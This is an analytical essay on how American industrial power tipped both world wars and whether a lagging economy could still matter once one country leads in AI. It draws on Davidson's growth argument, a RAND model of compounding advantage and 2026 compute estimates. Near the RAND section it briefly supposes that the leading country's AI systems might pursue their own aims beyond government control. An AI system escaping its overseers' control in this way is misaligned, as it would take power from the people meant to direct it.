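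Before O'Brien's book, Harrison had used the same kind of comparison to argue that the eastern front mattered most. He estimated that Germany lost 800,000 men, 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns at Stalingrad, compared with 75,000 men, 500 tanks and 1,000 guns in the battle of Egypt. The figure for men probably includes Germany's allies. O'Brien points out that Germany could replace the lost tanks and guns from its annual production. Harrison replies that this undervalues the men and the territory the two sides were fighting over. Factories stand on land, aircraft need airfields, and Germany was not fully disarmed until infantry occupied it. Alexander makes a similar point about the Pacific, where American heavy bombers could reach Japan only after American troops had captured the Mariana Islands.

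The dates also suggest that Germany lost the initiative on the Eastern Front. O'Brien thinks Germany's fate was settled in the summer of 1943, when its submarines could no longer seriously damage Allied convoys and the bombing of Germany grew heavier. By then the Red Army had stopped the Germans at Moscow and destroyed a German army at Stalingrad. In his 1988 article, Harrison treats the failure to defeat the Soviet Union in 1941–42 as the point at which Germany could no longer achieve its war aims, although the scale of its defeat was still undecided.

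The Soviets also gave the western Allies time to build their air and sea power. H. G. W. Davie, in *Phillips O'Brien's "How the war was won"*, argues that only maritime countries could choose this kind of war, because a country needed a "moat" to keep enemy armies away while it built the weapons. The Soviet Union had no moat, and most of the German army was fighting there while American shipyards and aircraft factories were expanding.

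Harrison concludes from O'Brien's book that the war "was decided everywhere at once". He reasons that each country divided its spending among ships, aircraft and infantry so that an extra dollar or rouble would do about as much good in any of them, so no single weapon or theatre could have been decisive. This is a poor test of decisiveness in the strict sense, because one more tank and one more bomber could have been equally useful in 1943 even if the Allies could not have managed without any bombers, or without the Red Army. He argues more convincingly that if the Soviet Union had lost, the war in the Atlantic and the Pacific would have become much harder, and President Truman would have acquired the atomic bomb in a very different situation.

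More recently, Harrison (2023) argues that economic warfare and fighting on land made each other more effective. Bombing refineries hurts an army much more when it is using up fuel and aircraft every day than when it is resting. On this view, the Red Army and the American air force could both have been decisive, since each needed the other.

### Which victory?

American production mattered least in stopping Germany. Britain held out in 1940 before much American equipment had arrived, and the Red Army won at Moscow in the days around the United States' entry into the war. In 1941 American factories produced fewer combat munitions than British factories, and much of that output went to America's own growing forces. Stalingrad is harder to judge, because historians dispute how much American aid mattered in 1942.

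The United States was probably decisive in the complete defeat of Germany. Without it, the remaining Allies would at best have roughly matched their enemies' resources, and Britain could hardly have invaded France. The Soviet Union might still have won, though later, as Glantz and House think. But without the bombing, Germany could have sent most of its fighters and anti-aircraft guns east. A stalemate seems at least as likely as a late Soviet victory.

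American production was decisive against Japan, and few historians would dispute this. By 1944 the American economy was almost eight times as large as Japan's, so Japan could not have matched American production even by devoting its whole economy to the war. No other Ally could have taken on the Japanese navy. Britain built only 651 major warships in 1942–44 and needed most of its fleet against Germany. China tied down a large Japanese army, but its economy had disintegrated, and it had no navy that could cut Japan off from its conquests.

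A fourth possible aim was to free western Europe without leaving it under Soviet control. Without American armies and supplies, this would probably have failed whichever way the war in the east had gone. If the Soviets had fought Germany to a stalemate, France and the Low Countries would have remained under German domination. If the Soviets had won alone, no large Western army would have been there to stop them, and Glantz and House imagine Soviet soldiers reaching the French Atlantic coast. American production also strengthened the Soviet position further east. Broadberry and Harrison point out that Western aid gave the Soviet Union a much more favourable victory than it could have won without it. Many people in the countries that sent the aid resented this after the war.

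## Why did America enter so late, and why did its strength not deter Germany or Japan?

The United States stayed out of the First World War for thirty-two months and out of the Second for twenty-seven. Most Americans did not want to fight in Europe, and their government could help the Allies without sending soldiers. Germany ended American neutrality in 1917 by sinking American ships. Japan ended it in December 1941 by attacking Pearl Harbor, and Germany declared war four days later. German and Japanese leaders knew that the American economy was far larger than their own. They thought they could win, or at least put themselves beyond reach, before the United States armed.

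### Neutrality before 1917

In 1914 the war in Europe did not seem to threaten the United States, which had an ocean for protection and no allies to defend. About a third of Americans were immigrants or the children of immigrants. More than 8 million came from German families, and many Irish Americans detested Britain. President Wilson feared that taking sides would set these groups against one another.

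Neutrality was also profitable. American exports to the Allies grew from about $825 million in 1914 to $3.2 billion in 1916, while the British blockade cut trade with Germany and Austria-Hungary to almost nothing. Critics later said that bankers and arms makers had dragged the country into war to protect this business. The timing is evidence against this claim, because in November 1916, when the Allies most needed credit, the Federal Reserve Board warned American banks against lending them more.

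Wilson hoped to end the war as a mediator, and he could do that only if the United States stayed neutral. He won re-election in November 1916 after his supporters campaigned on the slogan "He kept us out of war". In December he asked both sides to state their terms, and on 22 January 1917 he called for a "peace without victory". Germany's leaders had already decided on 9 January to sink merchant ships without warning.

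Even then, Wilson broke off diplomatic relations on 3 February but did not ask Congress for war until 2 April. By that time submarines had sunk several American ships, and British codebreakers had passed on a telegram in which the German foreign minister offered Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The Senate voted for war by 82 to 6 and the House of Representatives by 373 to 50.

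### Opinion in the 1930s

In a 1937 Gallup poll, 70 per cent of respondents called that vote a mistake. In January 1938 the House came within 21 votes of taking up Congressman Louis Ludlow's proposed constitutional amendment, which would have required a national referendum before Congress could declare war, except after an attack. The Neutrality Acts, which required foreign buyers to pay cash and carry the goods away themselves, came from the same mood.

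When war began in Europe, 84 per cent of the people Gallup questioned wanted the Allies to win, and 2 per cent wanted Germany to. But in January 1941, 88 per cent would still have voted to stay out. Opinion on aid changed much faster. In May 1940 about a third of Americans thought helping Britain was more important than keeping out of the war, and by the end of the year about 60 per cent did.

President Roosevelt therefore had public support for arming Britain but not for fighting beside it. Lend-Lease suited this mood, and Aspects of History's *Hitler's Greatest Mistake* describes it as an ingenious way around the neutrality laws. Roosevelt went further at sea, and Schmider's *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation* lists the steps he took in 1941: American yards repaired British warships, American troops moved into Iceland in July, and the US Navy began escorting convoys in mid-September. On 31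 October a German submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James* and killed more than a hundred of its crew. Roosevelt still did not ask for war, because he doubted that Congress would agree. In August the House had passed an extension of army conscripts' service by a single vote.

### The Holtzendorff memorandum

In 1916 the threat of American entry did restrain Germany. After a German submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex* in March, Wilson threatened to break off relations, and the German government promised not to sink merchant ships without warning. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, wanted to withdraw the promise. On 22 December he sent Field Marshal Hindenburg a memorandum on how submarines could defeat Britain before American help arrived. Holtzendorff (1916) reasoned in six steps.

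1. Germany had to win before August 1917. If the war went on longer, it would exhaust everyone, and Germany would lose its future as a world power.

2. Britain was keeping France and Italy in the war, and Britain lived on imports. It owned about 20 million tons of shipping, but only 6.75 million tons were bringing in its supplies. With 0.9 million tons from its allies and 3 million from neutral countries, the total was about 10.75 million.

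3. Harvests had been poor around the world. From February North America would have almost no wheat to spare, so Britain would have to fetch it from India and Australia. The longer voyages would tie up another 720,000 tons of ships.

4. Submarines that could attack without warning would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. Fear would keep two-fifths of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons, away from Britain. Together these losses came to 39 per cent of the 10.75 million tons.

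5. Britain could not manage on what was left. Its people lacked the discipline for strict rationing, its coal mines would run out of Scandinavian timber to hold up their roofs, and panic would do the rest. Britain would ask for peace within five months.

6. The United States would probably enter the war, but it would lack the ships to send many troops, and its money could not take the place of ships. The crews of German liners in American ports would wreck them before the Americans could use them. Once Britain had made peace, the United States would make peace too.

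Holtzendorff wanted to start unrestricted submarine warfare by 1 February, without giving neutral countries enough notice to negotiate. He thought continuing under the existing restrictions would sink only about 400,000 tons a month, or 18 per cent of the shipping in five months, too little to make Britain give in. One English translation, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, has British sea traffic falling "to" 39 per cent, but the arithmetic is correct only if traffic fell by 39 per cent.

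The figures came from a staff of economists, grain merchants and bankers whom Holtzendorff had recruited. Herwig writes in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that even Holtzendorff's opponents argued on the navy's terms. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, attacked the statistics three times in 1916 without changing the outcome. Hindenburg said that he fully expected war with America and that "the situation cannot get any worse". The Kaiser, the generals and the chancellor approved the unrestricted submarine campaign at Pless, the army's headquarters, on 9 January 1917.

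### Right about the ships, wrong about Britain

The submarines sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain did not ask for peace. By Herwig's figures, they sank an average of 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two, or about 3 million tons in the first five months. Holtzendorff was also nearly right about the American army, which had only about 200,000 men in France at the end of 1917.

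The British government adapted the economy to shortages, which Holtzendorff had assumed would bring it to a halt. Farmers ploughed up millions of acres of grassland, and bakers stretched wheat flour with other grains. The government stopped building houses and sent the timber to the mines. Most importantly, it gave grain priority over other cargoes. Britain needed about 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, so even very heavy losses would not starve the country as long as it could choose what the remaining ships brought.

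Holtzendorff also left out most of the world's shipping, some of which Britain could requisition or hire, and he dismissed convoys as easy targets. The German government weakened its own attempt to frighten neutral ships away by making agreements that let the Netherlands, Denmark and the other Scandinavian countries go on trading with Britain. Herwig thinks Germany had too few submarines. It had 111 in February 1917, of which about 32 were on patrol at any time, while a naval study of 1914 had called for at least 222. More boats would have made Britain's position harder, but the shortage does not excuse the memorandum's mistakes, because the existing boats met its target for sinkings.

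Germany's worst error concerned American money. Britain was within weeks of running out of dollars when the submarine campaign brought the United States into the war, and American government loans then paid for its supplies. The Tsar fell six weeks after the campaign began, so if the Germans had waited until summer, they would have faced a weaker coalition with much less money, though they could not have known this in January. The Americans also seized and repaired eighteen large German liners, which carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to France.

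### Japan chooses war

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which it could attack British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japanese funds in the United States. He may not have meant to stop all oil sales, but the officials who controlled the funds released no money for them, and Britain and the Dutch joined the embargo. Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it went to war. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told colleagues that autumn that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour.

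Japanese leaders knew how large the American economy was. An army research group under Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro had employed leading economists to compare the great powers, and estimated the combined economic strength of the United States and Britain at about twenty times Japan's. In August Colonel Iwakuro Hideo, just back from negotiations in Washington, gave senior officials the following comparison.

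| American capacity for each unit of Japanese capacity, as Iwakuro reported it | |
|---|---|
| Steel | 20 |
| Oil | more than 100 |
| Coal | 10 |
| Aircraft | 5 |
| Shipping | 2 |
| Labour | 5 |
| Overall | 10 |

Some of these officials used the imbalance as an argument for fighting soon. In July 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, and most of the new ships would arrive from 1943. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to be about 70 per cent as large as the American one at the end of 1941, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. If Japan was ever going to fight the United States, its best chance was to do so at once. Japan planned to seize the oil of the East Indies, fortify a ring of Pacific islands and hold out until the Americans tired of the war and accepted a settlement. It also counted on Germany to beat Britain or the Soviet Union. Admiral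 Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that.

On 6 September 1941 a conference before the Emperor agreed to prepare for war in case talks with Washington had failed by early October. According to JACAR, Japan's official archive of Asian historical records, the army minister, Tojo Hideki, then told his colleagues that he saw no prospect of a settlement. Tojo became prime minister in October, and the final decision for war came on 1 December.

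Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, calls the story a "drama of national suicide". The American strategist Jeffrey Record thinks the decision looks less irrational beside the alternatives, which he describes as economic suffocation or surrender. He is right that Japan could not simply wait, but "surrender" is too strong. The Americans wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina, which would have left it with Korea, Taiwan and its independence. Japan's leaders, above all the army, could not accept that after four years of fighting in China. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki adds a psychological explanation. People who face a certain loss often prefer a gamble that will probably leave them worse off, so the gloomy forecasts may have made war more attractive.

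### Hitler declares war

The day after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt asked Congress for war against Japan and did not mention Germany. Many in Britain, including Churchill, feared that the Americans would now concentrate on the Pacific. The United States suspended Lend-Lease at once, according to Kirkus Reviews. Germany's pact with Japan did not oblige it to join a war that Japan had started. If Hitler had done nothing, Roosevelt would have had to persuade Congress to fight a second enemy that had not attacked American territory, but Hitler declared war on the United States on 11 December.

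On 29 November Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that the enemy coalition, with American deliveries, could already build so many tanks that Germany had to negotiate peace. Hitler replied that there was almost no chance of a negotiated peace. The general in charge of army equipment had made a similar assessment a month earlier.

Adam Tooze's economic history of Nazi Germany, *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), sees a "mad logic" in Hitler's actions. Tooze thinks that by 1939 Hitler expected the United States to join Germany's enemies eventually. Germany would only fall further behind if it waited, according to *On the Eve Of Destruction*, The New York Sun's review of the book. The historian Richard Bessel explains in his Times Higher Education review, *Hitler's American dream* (2006), that Tooze sees the invasion of the Soviet Union partly as a way to get oil and grain for a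 final contest with Britain and America.

If Hitler thought in this way, he already took war with the United States for granted in December 1941. American factories were arming his enemies, and American warships were hunting his submarines. In March he had said that war with the United States was "sure to come sooner or later anyway". The journalist Andrew Nagorski, reviewing *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, agrees that the two countries were all but at war, but he doubts that this fully explains why Hitler thought the gamble worth taking.

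Hitler believed that Jews controlled American policy, so American hostility seemed permanent to him. History News Network's *80 Years Ago, Hitler's Declaration of War Against the United States* recounts that he had treated the Jews of Europe as hostages for American good behaviour. His forces had already murdered at least a million people, mainly Soviet Jews. On 12 December he told Nazi leaders that the world war had come and that the extermination of the Jews must follow.

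Other historians explain the declaration differently. In 1965 Andreas Hillgruber argued that Hitler knew his campaign in Russia had failed and wanted to hide that he had lost the initiative. Schmider objects that this reads the self-destructive Hitler of 1945 back into 1941, when German armies were still close to Moscow. Eberhard Jäckel argued in 1981 that Hitler expected American entry very soon and wanted Japan in the war to divide American forces between two oceans. Ian Kershaw (2007) puts more weight on the clashes in the Atlantic. According to a review on HistoryNet, Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman think in *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021) that Hitler was betting the United States could not arm itself while keeping Lend-Lease going.

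Gerhard Weinberg, also writing for HistoryNet, argues that Hitler had wanted to fight America since the 1920s but was waiting for a navy. Germany's planned battleships would take years to build, but Japan already had a large fleet. In the spring of 1941 German leaders promised Japan that they would join it in a war against the United States, and Hitler urged it to strike soon, before the Americans grew stronger. Weinberg thinks Hitler despised the Americans and gave their army no credit for Germany's defeat in 1918, which he blamed on traitors at home.

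Schmider calls Hitler's declaration of war on the United States an opportunistic gamble and maintains that Hitler never underestimated the country. Nagorski disagrees, citing Hitler's prediction in September 1940 that American rearmament would not peak before 1945. American war production peaked in November 1943. The two views are partly compatible, because Hitler could fear American industry in the long run and still think it would be slow. To gamble on winning in 1942, he needed to believe only that it would be slow. For six months his submarines did sink great numbers of ships off the American coast.

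### When a threat comes too slowly

American power did restrain Germany and Japan for a time. Germany kept the *Sussex* promise for nine months. Between 1939 and 1941 Hitler repeatedly ordered his navy to avoid incidents with American ships. According to Weinberg, the Japanese once told Germany that they would not invade Malaya until 1946, when the United States was due to give up its bases in the Philippines.

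The threat of American entry stopped restraining German and Japanese leaders once they came to think that holding back would not prevent it. By January 1917 the Americans were already supplying the Allies with shells and food, and by the summer of 1941 they had cut off Japan's oil. Hitler saw Lend-Lease as proof that Roosevelt had chosen a side. All three governments also saw their own position getting worse, as Germans went hungry in 1917, Japan's oil stocks shrank, and Hitler failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly.

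The delay in American mobilization gave Germany and Japan an opening. After April 1917 the United States took more than a year to put a large army into the field. After Pearl Harbor, even with a head start, it needed about eighteen months to come close to its peak output of munitions. An enemy that expected to lose a long war could reasonably consider trying to win a short one in that time. Holtzendorff estimated the American delay well but underestimated how long Britain could last, as Hitler did with the Soviet Union.

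Preparing for war could temporarily increase the danger of attack. The warships Congress ordered in 1940 would not be finished in time to protect anything in 1941, but the Japanese navy knew that once they were, it would lose its chance to fight on favorable terms. The United States was also sending heavy bombers to the Philippines in the autumn of 1941 and expected to have a strong force there by the spring of 1942, which gave Japan another reason to attack before then. Without those preparations, though, the United States would have been even less ready in December 1941.

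### Would an earlier commitment have prevented either war?

An American promise to fight would almost certainly not have deterred Germany in 1914. The American regular army had about 100,000 men, and Germany planned to defeat France in six weeks. German generals had already accepted the risk of fighting Britain, which was much closer and had the largest navy in the world. An American army ready to sail in January 1917 might have mattered more, because it would have undermined the sixth step of Holtzendorff's argument, but it would also have needed ships. Former president Theodore Roosevelt and General Leonard Wood had been campaigning for a larger army since 1914.

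The argument that an American commitment would have deterred Germany is stronger for the Second World War. In 1919 Wilson signed a treaty promising to defend France against a German attack. The Senate never voted on it, and the matching British promise lapsed as a result. Churchill later called the Second World War "the unnecessary war", and some historians think that a lasting American guarantee would have made Hitler's opponents bolder and his generals more cautious. Tooze's account weakens this argument. If Hitler already expected America to join his enemies, an American promise in 1938 or 1939 would have done little to change his expectations. It might even have hurried him, since Bessel's review describes growing American hostility as one reason he wanted to strike early. The British and French guarantee to Poland in 1939 did not stop him either, though both countries had far larger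 forces ready than the United States.

Historians also disagree about whether American firmness led to war with Japan. Paul Schroeder argued in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations* (1958) that Washington could have avoided war in 1941 by settling for a halt to Japan's advance instead of insisting that it leave China. Others doubt that Japan's army would have kept such a bargain. Roosevelt had put off an oil embargo for a year because he feared it would drive Japan to seize the East Indies, as it eventually did.

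Any commitment that might have deterred Germany in 1939 would probably have required stationing American soldiers in Europe in peacetime, and Congress would not have sent them given public opinion at the time. After 1945 the United States did keep troops in western Europe and Japan. No great power attacked either place, but the United States also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much the troops contributed to deterrence.

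## Could an economy behind the AI leader still tip a balance?

American entry could tip both world wars because the American economy was very large and the fighting went on long enough for it to mobilize. The United States lost little of its advantage in size by waiting, since Axis output rose by only about a third between 1938 and 1941, largely through Germany's conquest of France.

An economy outside a future war might not have time to tip the balance if AI came to do most of the world's production. The country that led in AI might grow so fast that other large economies soon became small by comparison, or it might win before anyone else could mobilize. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. This section considers only whole economies as reserves, though idle workers and idle AI systems might be reserves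 of a different kind.

### How a lead could grow

Tom Davidson makes the economic case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. But if a country could turn its output into chips and robots that do the work of people, the added labour would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Each doubling would come sooner than the one before, and the bigger economy would grow at a higher percentage rate.

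In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. An economy that starts with output Y0 then has, after time t,

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where k is a constant that sets the pace. Suppose that world output starts at 1, with 0.6 in the leading bloc and 0.4 in the other. When kt = 1, the leader produces 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 and the other bloc 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67, so the leader's share is 69 per cent. The years in the table assume that the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year.

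| kt | Year | Leader's output | Other bloc's output | Leader's share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 86 |
| 1.6 | 32 | 15 | 1.11 | 93 |

Little changes for twenty years. By year 30 the leader is growing at 30 per cent a year, roughly two to three times as fast as the United States grew between 1940 and 1944, depending on the estimate of wartime output. The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, which is impossible, so it can only describe a phase that ends when land, energy or minerals run short. The result also depends on growth speeding up, because if both blocs grew at a steady 20 per cent a year, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

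By the same formula, a reserve that waits too long can no longer tip the balance. Suppose the leader has 45 per cent of world output, its rival 30 and an uncommitted country 25. At the start the uncommitted country can tip the balance, because 30 and 25 together exceed 45. If all three grow separately, then at kt = 1.5 the leader produces 1.38 times the initial world output and the other two together only 0.95. If those two had joined their economies at the start, they would be producing 3.14.

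### Trade and copying

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that economies can join together mostly through trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with each other and had the same AI, together they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

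He thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. The comparison is loose because Britain began with about 1 per cent and took four centuries, and by 1913 Germany and the United States had both overtaken it. But the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output.

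No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips pass through many stages in different countries, and a leader that cut itself off would have to recreate the missing ones. Davidson imagines that everyone's output falls to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and it could recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. But he assumes that everyone would lose the same share. A leader without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, might lose much more than the Dutch would.

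The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. A rival can train its own AI on the answers of a better one, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's workers and factories also lie outside any one leading country. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to factory owners abroad, so their AI systems would, for example, tell German workers how to build robots in German plants, and those robots would build the next generation there too. He expects that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States even if America had a big lead.

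To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it would probably do so only as part of an alliance that extended today's controls on chip exports to shut out authoritarian countries, or after a small group had seized power. Members of such an alliance might worry that if people who own 51 per cent of the world economy can abandon the rest, those who own 26 per cent could later abandon the other 25. He doubts that this worry would stop an alliance with a common ideology.

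In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that copying happens at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers who took a year to imitate a product would finish long after it was obsolete. Spies would also learn less once AI systems did the secret work. The reader concluded that even a small country with a head start of some months could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI of their own, or buy it from competing American companies, and that it would speed up copying as much as inventing. Their disagreement comes down to whether other countries would have comparable AI during those months. Davidson added that, even without copying, the new robots would be made on European soil. The reader thought this would not change the outcome, noting that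 Europeans had once built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India. When Davidson said that other governments could tax what was made in their countries, the reader agreed that they would get a substantial share of the profits if the leading country allowed it.

A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote to Davidson that the United States cannot dominate Russia or North Korea because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons, even though the American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's and a thousand times as large as North Korea's. Davidson admitted that he had overlooked this, though he thought a big enough technological lead might eventually remove the threat. Unless that happens, a nuclear power can avoid conquest without an outside reserve, whereas Britain in 1917 and the Soviet Union in 1942 could not be sure of doing so.

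### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a more detailed model of the problem for RAND, an American research organization. He calls an economic advantage decisive when it reinforces itself until the follower can no longer close the gap by any realistic policy. He leaves open whether such an advantage would bring military or political power.

The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware, and sometimes in other capital. Better AI spreads more widely, wider use gives developers experience that helps them improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, copying and catching up shrink each gap by some percentage a year.

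If hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

Here β measures how much use improves AI, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and λx and λz are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades. In his "development flywheel" example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows even though copying is fairly quick. The lead also grows in an intelligence explosion, where better AI speeds up AI research enough to outpace copying.

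Nobody knows the true values, so he drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The table shows where the two blocs stood after twenty years in the runs with quick investment responses.

| Head start | Lead fades, per cent of runs | Lead grows but stays under 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
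|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 6 months | 20 | 27 | 53 |
| 12 months | 21 | 23 | 57 |
| 24 months | 22 | 16 | 62 |

When investment responds slowly, between 39 and 58 per cent of runs reach the hundredfold gap. Sytsma concludes that competition has two regimes, one where an early lead fades and one where it compounds. A longer head start hardly changes which regime applies, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. To become a hundred times richer in twenty years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Where the lead grows but stays under a hundredfold, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

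These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the number that determines whether AI research speeds itself up from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive, meaning an intelligence explosion occurred, in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. By a rough count, nearly four-fifths of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the others. The results are therefore mildly reassuring for anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

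Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, supplies and new infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| Hundredfold gaps prevented within twenty years, per cent | Weak policy | Medium | Strong |
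|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Denial, without one | 30 | 68 | 93 |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Containment, without one | 10 | 15 | 19 |

Intervention becomes less effective as the gap widens. In the runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it starts early, twice as many as if it starts when the gap is already fivefold. Without an explosion, strong denial works almost as well late as early, though weaker denial loses more of its effect when it starts late. There is also more time to intervene without an explosion. Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about fourteen and a half years, compared with about ten years with an explosion.

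The model has no third countries or alliances, so it has no outside reserve and makes denial look easier than it would be. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly cut off the leader's chips unless it, or a friendly country, controlled something the leader needed. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people never lose control of it. If the leading country's AI systems began pursuing their own aims, its government might not control the economy that made it strong.

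### Reasons to expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. Economists usually treat machines and workers as partners, so that each is worth less without the other. An appendix by Sytsma gives a formula that allows for this. If each human worker has A units of AI labour to work with, effective labour per worker is

(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

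and σ measures how easily AI can take the place of people. If it can do so perfectly, ε is 1 and effective labour is simply 1 + A. Raising A from 1 to 99 then increases effective labour fiftyfold, from 2 to 100. If σ is 0.5, which means that the two are poor substitutes, the same increase only doubles it, from 0.5 to 0.99. However much AI a country adds, effective labour never passes 1, because the work that only people can do holds everything else back.

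Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the timing of a lasting lead but not rule one out. This is right if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1. If it is below 1, extra AI adds less and less as it accumulates, so a lead in using it is worth little.

Believers in fast growth can reply that AGI, by definition, leaves no work that only people can do, but building physical things would still take time. Sytsma cites estimates of two and a half to six and a half years to build a chip factory and up to five and a half for a data centre. Davidson thinks that after AGI the world's stock of machines and buildings might double in about a year, which is very fast by historical standards but much slower than software can improve. Experiments also take time, especially in fields such as drug development. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks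 whether AI will widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and calls AI's future impact uncertain.

If growth stays close to normal, a large economy behind the AI leader would keep its size for decades. The main question would be whether it could turn that size into something useful in a war.

### The gaps in late 2026

The leading economies are close in output but far apart in compute, the hardware that trains and runs AI systems. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, China 20 per cent and the European Union 15 per cent. In May 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 per cent.

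Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on its roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they held. They estimated that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the central estimate. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they would still be far smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of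 what Colossus 2 has now.

Chip production explains most of this difference. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Each Huawei chip does about a seventh as much work, so Huawei's total computing output will be roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei is also short of fast memory chips, though Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

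China has more computing power than its own factories provide, because its companies rent it abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a story in the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times what Horinger has, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But a country that rents its compute can lose it at short notice. In late November, Parekh (2026) wrote in the American newsletter *AI* that Washington and the American AI companies were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips, smuggling them and training their models on American ones. He thinks the American lead in models has grown to nine months, from between three and six.

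The leader can also choose to narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. A coalition of all these countries would have about three-quarters of today's world output but, on those assumptions, less than a third of the compute. Russia in 1914 similarly had a large economy that its government could not easily use for war. If AI did most production, compute would probably be a better measure of a country's strength than output.

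### Time and bottlenecks

An economy behind the leader might also run out of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It notes that if all of history had moved ten times faster, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months. But not everything would speed up equally, and people and parliaments would still need time to decide. If a future reserve took about three years to mobilize, as the United States did in the 1940s, while technology advanced ten times faster, its weapons would be as outdated as thirty-year-old weapons were then.

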